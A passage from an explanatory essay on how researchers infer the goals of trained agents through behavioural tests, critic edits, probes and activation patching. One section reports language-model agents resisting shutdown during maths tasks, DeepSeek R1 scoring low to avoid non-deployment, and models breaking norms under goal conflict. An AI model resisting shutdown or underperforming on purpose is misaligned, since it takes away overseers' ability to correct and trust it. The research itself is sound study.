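Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. These findings are compatible because each concerns particular colours and shapes. In Brown and Young's fitted model, M is 8.9 for the cross with itself, 6.1 for both the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond, so red has a weaker effect than the cross but a stronger one than the diamond. Brown and Young did not test the thin diagonal line, which may have an even weaker effect than the diamond.

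The size of the objects probably matters too. Brown and Young drew each maze square at 16 by 16 pixels. Langosco and colleagues' mazes could be 25 squares wide in an image 64 pixels wide, which leaves less than three pixels for the width of each square. A network can detect yellow in a patch that small, but little of the object's shape remains.

The colour contrast also differed. The yellow and red objects in the gem test share the red channel, so changing the line from yellow to red removed only part of its colour, whereas Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a single channel. The two teams also used different image-processing networks. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it is unclear which mattered most. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's green line shows that changing colour alone can reverse many agents' choices.

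### Editing a state and reading the critic

A researcher can change one feature of a state and see how the critic's value estimate responds, instead of watching what the agent chooses. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and plus or minus 0.1 when it gains or loses health. They trained an agent with PPO for 10 billion steps and took states from 10,000 episodes. For each edit, they predicted from the game's rules which version of the state should have the highest value. The table shows how often the critic's values matched these predictions.

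| Edit | Expected result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present or absent, iron pickaxe held or not | Highest with both | 95.61% |
| Iron present or absent, stone pickaxe held or not | Highest with both | 87.67% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher when ripe | 99.31% |
| Inventories swapped between early and late states | Late inventory lowers value in both | 89.06% |
| Water in view or not, at different health and drink levels | Water adds most when both levels are low | 82.25% |
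| Cow in view or not, at different health and food levels | Cow adds most when both levels are low | 83.24% |

A critic that ranked the four versions of the diamond state at random would succeed only a quarter of the time. The results are good evidence that the critic had learned how diamonds, tools and health are connected.

They don't isolate the agent's goal, because value responds to means as well as ends. Holding an iron pickaxe brings no reward, but it raises the value of a state with a diamond because it makes the diamond collectable. After the first drink, water matters only through its effects on health. In the corridor, removing the key and turning the coin to silver both lower the value of the start, but only the metal matters to the coin agent for its own sake.

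Even the direction of a change in the critic's estimate can mislead. When Naderi and colleagues added wood, stone and pickaxes to an empty inventory, the estimate generally fell, although all these items are useful. The agent has no memory, and in normal play a full inventory means it has already collected many of the one-time rewards, leaving fewer to collect. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent dislikes tools.

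The plant edit comes closest to isolating a reward, because it changes only the ripeness of a plant the agent is about to eat. This changed the value by 0.652 on average. But an unripe plant may ripen later, and eating also reduces hunger, so this figure too combines a reward with its consequences.

A critic estimates the designers' reward, which may not be what the policy pursues. Editing states can help find candidate features, but telling which of them the policy pursues requires observing its choices.

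An agent's choices also may not show whether it values something as a means or as an end. In Crafter, 69% of episodes ended with the agent in lava. By then it had often collected most of the available rewards, and food, water or energy was nearly always low, so it could expect to lose health. Lava ends the episode without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it no longer walked into lava. The first agent probably valued lava only as a way to avoid losses.

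### Training schemes that let a proxy survive

Training on the levels that expose a proxy in testing can also remove the proxy, if the agent sees them often enough. If such levels are rare, ordinary training can stop at a proxy policy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculate how much return that policy can lose later. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is best for the proxy can fall short of the best true return by more than an amount C. If a share β of the levels in later use are distinguishing, the proxy policy can lose more than βC on average. With returns between 0 and 1, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, this loss exceeds 0.45. A policy with nearly the lowest achievable worst-case regret avoids such a loss.

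They then measured what share of training levels must be distinguishing to remove the proxy, using three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner and key worlds kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to remove it.

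The regret-based methods keep a store of levels and train most on those where the agent's return seems to fall furthest below the best possible. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version could edit levels and had access to the best possible return for each. It worked in all three worlds even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

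A method that doesn't know the best possible return has to estimate it from the best result so far. In mazes with many keys and few chests, agents seldom achieve a high return by luck, so the estimate is too low and the method underestimates how far the agent falls short. The method that could edit levels then selected too few of these mazes, and its agents did worse than those trained on a fixed mixture.

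Given these numbers, a feature should stay on the list of candidates in the first step of the testing procedure unless training often separated it from the reward. A policy can learn to pursue a proxy even if training separated that proxy from the reward in several percent of levels.

### Changing one fact for a language-model agent

Researchers have used the same approach with agents built from language models. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown while working through maths problems. A model might do this because it values staying in operation, or because it can't finish the problems once it is off. In the second case, staying on is only a means, like the key.

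Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a test meant to separate these explanations in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command repeatedly to get maths problems and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that running the command again would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately, and they ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

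| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

The last version corresponds to leaving the corridor's door open. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and it allowed the shutdown. The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive, but that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible. If none of 1,000 runs shows resistance, the true rate for that exact set-up is probably below 0.3%, but other wording may produce more resistance.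 Palisade's own clarified instructions didn't fully remove it.

A commenter on the write-up objected that the model may still have seen shutdown as an obstacle to its task but given more weight to an explicit instruction. The commenter argued that people should worry about the reasoning that led it to resist. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to complete a particular task differs from a general tendency to seek survival, and that the experiment gives no additional evidence of that tendency. Both agree that the model treated staying on as a means of completing its task, but they disagree about how much that matters.

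*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes over 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 environments. The researchers switched 12 factors on and off at random, including human monitoring, a conflict between the model's aims and its operators', and the date of the scenario. They measured how often models broke norms or went against what people intended. About half of the explained change in behaviour came from six factors that would matter to an agent with goals of its own, such as monitoring, and the rest came from six that would not, such as the date. A conflict of aims made unsanctioned behaviour roughly 1.5 times as common, but the institute leaves open whether this was because models pursued their own aims or because the conflict drew attention to the opportunity.

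Changing only one thing in a text is hard. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), describe a test in which a document warned that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs. This looked like an effort to protect itself, but its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed a misleading sentence, lengthened the document and marked the warning as meant for developers only, the rate fell to 6.5%. They attribute the low scores to confusion about what the user wanted. That explanation is plausible, but they changed several things at once, and the developer label may also have made the model attend less to the threat. *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls such edits the most effective way its researchers found to check an explanation,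 but cautions that it can be hard to determine what an edit changes.

### What the tests can miss

Twenty features that can each be present or absent give over a million kinds of object and more than 500 billion pairs to test. Researchers therefore have to assume that most features don't interact, and that assumption can fail. Brown and Young could describe their agents' choices more accurately by giving every object its own score than by adding up values for colour and shape. Part of that improvement is expected because separate scores use more numbers, but some agents may value a particular combination more than its parts would suggest. All their tests offered just two objects, so they don't show how an agent would choose among three.

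Test states can be unnatural too. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which is itself useful, so they were comparing two useful items. Removing a pickaxe from the inventory can also create a state that would rarely occur in play, where the critic's estimate may be poor for reasons unrelated to pickaxes. Language models can recognise that a situation is artificial. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original version, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The same was true of 89% of the failures after an advance warning.

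Finally, an agent's goal may vary with context. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their agents in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents reached the cheese reliably in certain positions and failed in others. A tester who tried only the successful positions would have concluded that those agents pursued cheese.

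## Evidence from inside the network, and features people have no name for

Behavioural tests examine only what an agent does, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, they can't recover both its goal and its model of the world. With a trained network, researchers can also record the activations, the numbers its units compute on the way from an image to an action, and change them to see what the agent does next.

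### Reading a feature with a probe

To probe the corridor agent for the coin's metal, a researcher records its activations in many corridors, labels each recording as gold or silver, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, on them. If the probe identifies the metal correctly in new corridors, the activations encode it. Researchers keep probes simple to avoid trivial results, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains. A large probe might work out the metal itself from visual detail that the agent never processes further.

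A network can encode a feature without using it, and a probe sometimes succeeds where changing the activations has no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in grids presented as text. They used probes to predict what each square contained. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly. Across grid sizes, the neural network probe identified 83–99% of goal squares but also marked some neighbouring squares as the goal.

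The researchers then replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's behavior. Its action probabilities changed only when they replaced activations in every layer, and only at the text of the grid or just before the action. The model may well have used the goal's location, with other layers compensating for the edited one, but the probe's success did not show where, or whether, it did so. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link open.

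Probes can still help separate a strange goal from a mistaken belief. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the grid had matched the map the probe decoded. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, but many failures look like those of an agent that was pursuing the goal and misjudged where it was.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how strongly each part affects the network's output. One method blurs a small patch, measures how much the action scores change, and repeats this across the image. Another computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and a third masks whole objects.

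Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. So they tested three such explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit.

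In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Shifting the bricks sideways gave evidence against a popular explanation of skilled play, that the agent learns to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The saliency map lights up around the tunnel, and if the explanation were right, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift. Instead, the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

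The other two tests used Amidar, in which the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, for example by freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. All four lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent did respond to the display, but the map could not be used to tell which changes would harm it. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no substantial relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter on the maps. Moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

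A saliency map involves a kind of experiment on pixels, in which blurring a patch of the input produces images the game could never show. Blurring the coin in the corridor would obscure its metal, its shape and the fact that a coin is there at all, so if the coin lit up on the map, we would not know which of these mattered. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses for proper experiments. Langosco and colleagues used one this way on the CoinRun critic, where the wall at the end of the level lit up at least as much as the coin.

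### Replacing activations

A researcher can test whether a network uses its representation of a feature by changing that representation and leaving the image alone. Suppose the corridor agent is looking at a gold coin. The researcher replaces the activations that seem to encode the coin's metal with ones recorded from a silver coin, then runs the rest of the network. If the agent now acts as it would for silver, the later layers use those activations. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that such edits must be selective. Corrupting unrelated information could also change the action. As a control, the researcher can copy the same activations from a different corridor that also has a gold coin, which should not change the action.

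Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran this experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

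About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers found by inspection that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they then studied decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

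The channels must also carry something other than the cheese's position that affects the mouse, because otherwise the second figure would have been zero. The network may still have used the channels in the 60% of cases without a change. The mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway, or the old and new positions may have been in the same direction.

Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by editing activations. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would take each step of the direct path to a chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not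 find.

They describe these channels as goal representations, but the edits may have changed what the mouse perceived and left its goal alone. In another experiment, they computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the difference did not make the cheese more attractive. If the edit had controlled how much the mouse valued cheese, we would expect it to work in both directions. A change in perception would explain why it didn't, since adding the difference would have little effect on a mouse that already sees the cheese.

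Even a clean replacement experiment shows only that the policy uses a feature, which is weaker than showing that its goal depends on that feature. Overwriting the activations for the key would change the first step of both the coin agent and the end agent, while overwriting those for the metal would change nothing in the ordinary corridor. Replacement experiments therefore need the same carefully designed environments as the behavioural tests.

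*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such edits can often change an agent's plans. Researchers used probes to find where a box-pushing agent represented its planned moves, then used what the probes had learned to force particular plans on it. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% with untrained probes, and edits to the boxes' routes succeeded 56–81% of the time. A plan is a means of reaching a goal, so being able to rewrite the plan is little evidence of what the goal is.

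### More than one goal in one network

Experiments on the cheese network also cast doubt on whether it has a single behavioural objective. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a decision square and tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top right corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese, so the three distances removed over a third of the errors. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the context determines which.

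One could object that a single reward function might produce the same pattern. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at c and the corner at k, and from the decision square they are n and m steps away. With discounting, it should go to the cheese whenever

cγⁿ > kγᵐ.

Such a mouse would switch between the two destinations as the distances changed, although its goal stayed the same. But this formula measures distance only in steps. In a maze, cheese on the other side of a thin wall can be many steps away, and Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after they had accounted for steps. The result mostly held across more than a dozen networks with different training regions for the cheese. A simple trade-off between two rewards therefore doesn't fit these findings.

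Other single-goal explanations remain possible. The mouse might always want the cheese but tend to overlook it when it is far away in the image. We could also write a reward function that includes the straight-line distance to the cheese, although it would do little more than summarise the behaviour. The choice of description may not matter much for prediction. It matters more that the mouse pursues cheese only in some mazes, and that this depends partly on straight-line distance, which has no bearing on how soon the mouse could eat.

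The CoinRun agent was divided in another way. Its critic assigned high value to the end wall, but its actor ran through it. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, but every training episode ended at the coin, just before the wall, so training did not require the two to agree about what lay beyond the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

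### A feature missing from the list

Probes, replacement experiments and cue-conflict tests all start from a feature someone has thought of. A probe needs labels for that feature, and the other two need situations that differ in a chosen respect. In CoinRun, someone had to consider the wall as a possible goal before an experiment could favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

"Move right" is only one description that fits the evidence so far. The agent might be pressing the button for "right" whenever it can, or trying to get as far as possible from where it started. Either rule would also have taken it through the wall. Starting the agent near the right-hand end of a level, with a long open stretch to its left, would distinguish the second rule from "move right". But there may be other rules that nobody has thought to write down. Similarly, many agents tested with the yellow gem and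 the red line turned out to follow a single colour channel instead of colour or shape as people understand them. Atrey and colleagues also caution that an agent's concepts may be quite different from the ones we would use to describe its game.

For a language model, the list of features its goal depends on has to cover more than its current task. When Arghal and colleagues removed a locked door from their grid but left the key, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time, though its instructions gave it no reason to. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games from text it saw during training.

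Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features without naming them first. They turn a network's activations h into a list z of numbers that are zero or positive, most of them zero, from which a decoder can rebuild h. The hope is that each number will stand for one feature. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on a policy's activations by minimising

‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖².

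The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations D(z). The second penalises activity in z, which keeps most of its entries at zero. The third trains G to predict the scores ℓ that the policy gives to its actions, so training favours features that are relevant to behaviour. In the ordinary corridor, this term would do nothing to preserve information about the coin's metal.

A person then has to work out what each entry of z stands for, usually by looking at the situations that activate it, and this step again relies on human concepts. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders because earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on features found with linear probes. To find the entries that represented a connection between two squares, the paper first compared mazes with and without that connection. This works when we already suspect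 that the network represents connections, but an entry that responds to an unfamiliar combination of walls, distances and colours may look like noise.

### Goals defined in the agent's own terms

John Wentworth describes a deeper version of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He discusses human values by treating a person as an idealised reasoner, which has a model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a function of variables in that model. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the reasoner infers them from what it sees rather than observing them directly. For instance, people care about trees and other people's happiness, but their eyes only receive light.

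Wentworth holds that people want others to actually be happy, not just to appear happy. This is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that "happiness" is a variable in a person's model of the world, because the model may be wrong about what exists. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving this person what they want. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, the variables in an agent's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

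The same problem arises when people study a trained network, with the roles reversed. Suppose the corridor agent's goal is to maximize an internal quantity Z at the end of an episode. In training, Z was high at gold coins and low at silver ones, and at every fork with one coin of each kind, the agent takes a detour to reach the gold. We would conclude that its goal depends on the metal, which is true within that range of environments. But Z might also be high at a brass doorknob or at a silver coin under a yellow lamp. Tests that varied only the metal of the coins could not show this, so we would describe the goal as "gold" even if the agent did not distinguish gold from brass.

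If the agent goes to the doorknob, we also need to decide whether it has made a mistake. It may want gold and have misidentified the doorknob, or it may want whatever makes Z high, in which case it got what it wanted. Wentworth points out that behaviour depends only on an agent's estimates of its latent variables, so we can't infer from behaviour how the agent would value the actual situation when those estimates are wrong. We also can't infer how much the agent cares about things its choices never affect, such as the happiness of people it will never meet.

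Some theorems show when a researcher can recover an agent's model of its environment from its responses. *Math for AI safety* describes one that applies when the researcher knows the agent's utility function and the agent stays close to optimal under each of a large set of changes to the environment. The agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of the environment. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of n smaller ones. An algorithm can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

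These results don't solve the pointers problem. The first requires us to know the goal already, and it doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. Both also describe the environment with variables the researcher supplies. An agent could predict those variables perfectly in the corridor while its goal was a function of Z.

### When the agent's model changes

An agent's model of the world can also change after it has acquired a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what the goal then means. He imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it can then no longer use its goal to judge which states are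 better. Defining the goal by what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, because the possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate its own inputs.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let U give the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A second map goes from the old model to the new one, and both maps are chosen so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar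 observations. This is an approximate bisimulation, except that it leaves out reward.

He tries this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns there are five squares. A search program finds a map that matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. The map splits the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent's translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as we would hope.

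The result is less clear if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map then gives a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent now places some value on the middle square, which its old model did not contain, and its original goal does not determine whether this is correct.

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. His program found several different solutions, and he kept the best from ten runs. The calculation becomes impractical for large models. The method also depends heavily on the agent's senses. In the corridor with the key and the coin, gold and silver episodes have exactly the same structure of moves, so the map can match gold with gold only because the two metals look different. An agent that received new sensors could not rely on that difference, and de Blanc leaves that case open.

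If further training changes how a network represents coins, nobody chooses how whatever goal it had translates into the new representation. The goal may carry over, shift or disappear, depending on how the later layers adapt. Evidence about a policy's goal therefore applies to the network as it was when someone tested it.

### Would different agents form the same concepts?

The concept of a tree is less troublesome than that of a ghost. Wentworth observes that "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that pattern, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. This suggests that a network's concepts might often match ours because both reflect patterns in the world.

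The natural abstraction hypothesis is that there are compact summaries of the world, useful for prediction, which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on. This summary of the hypothesis is quoted in *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against it. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth describes such a summary of the world as the information about one part of a system that is relevant to parts far away from it. In a gas, a standard example, the exact position of each molecule soon stops mattering to anything at a distance, while pressure, volume and temperature continue to matter.

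A tester's list of features is likely to contain the ones a network uses if the hypothesis holds for coins, keys and metals. Otherwise, even many careful tests may miss the relevant feature.

*Natural Abstraction* (2023) examines the idea in a simple setting. An agent observes one of several contexts, reduces it to one of a few messages, then chooses an action knowing only the message. Its utility depends on the context and the action. The agent's abstraction is the way it sorts contexts into messages. An abstraction is optimal if no other with the same number of messages allows a higher expected utility.

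In this setting, every deterministic way of grouping contexts is optimal for some utility function. Given any division of the contexts into k groups, we can assign a different action to each group and set the utility to 1 if the agent takes the action assigned to the actual context's group, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows the group always gets 1. Any other division into k groups must put contexts from two of the original groups together, so an agent that knows only that division will sometimes choose wrongly.

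In the corridor, the coin is gold or silver and the wallpaper is red or blue, which makes four equally likely contexts. The agent can keep only one of two messages, and there are seven ways to divide four contexts into two groups. One divides them by metal and one by wallpaper. Another, for which people have no everyday word, puts gold with red and silver with blue in one group, and the two remaining combinations in the other. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for going left in the first group and right in the second, it can get 1 every time by using this last division. If it knows only the metal or only the wallpaper, it averages ½, the same as guessing.

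### What the grouping result refutes

The result refutes the idea that some abstractions are best for every possible goal, whatever the world is like. The post also uses Blackwell's theorem to show that one way of sorting contexts is at least as good as another for every utility function only if it contains all of the other's information. Information that is useful for one goal can be useless for another.

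The proof does not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns a wide variety of systems in a world with a particular structure. It needs a utility function that can reward any action in any context, regardless of what happens next. For example, the function could reward going left when the coin is gold and the wallpaper is red. Different agents in a real environment share the same physics, so an action has the same consequences for all of them. In *Natural Abstraction*, which adds a shared world and makes utility depend only on outcomes, all goals can favour the same abstraction.

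In one of its examples, the context has two independent parts, which we can picture as a lamp with four colours and a dial with five settings. To bring about any outcome it wants, the agent must match its action to either the lamp or the dial. Matching the lamp fails 1% of the time, and matching the dial never fails. With four messages, an agent that tracks the lamp succeeds 99% of the time, while one that tracks the dial has one message too few and succeeds at most 80% of the time. So whatever outcome the agent prefers, it does best to track the lamp if it has four messages and the dial if it has five.

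Agents of the same capacity would therefore use the same features in this world, while agents of different capacities would use unrelated ones. Researchers who study a large network with human concepts, or with concepts from a smaller network, may therefore miss the features it uses. However, the example world is contrived to produce this result, and the post does not establish how often real environments behave like it. The model also leaves out distance and time, both of which matter to Wentworth's account of why abstractions should converge.

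A more modest position is that agents converge on similar concepts when they learn under similar pressures. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to evolution, which gave sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs similar bodies although their ancestors were very different. Such convergence could be real and useful but disappear when the network's architecture or training changes. On this view, we should trust human concepts most to describe networks that learned from data and tasks like our own, and least to describe a small network trained only on corridors.

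Even strong convergence would help us identify an agent's means more than its goals. The post relates natural abstractions to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same resources. The information useful for most goals is whatever gives an agent more control over what happens. In the corridor, that includes whether the agent holds the key, because almost any goal beyond the door requires it. The coin's metal matters only to agents whose goals involve it. Because we share a world with the agent, we have good reason to expect it to have a concept of the key, but much less reason to expect it to divide coins into gold and silver as we do.
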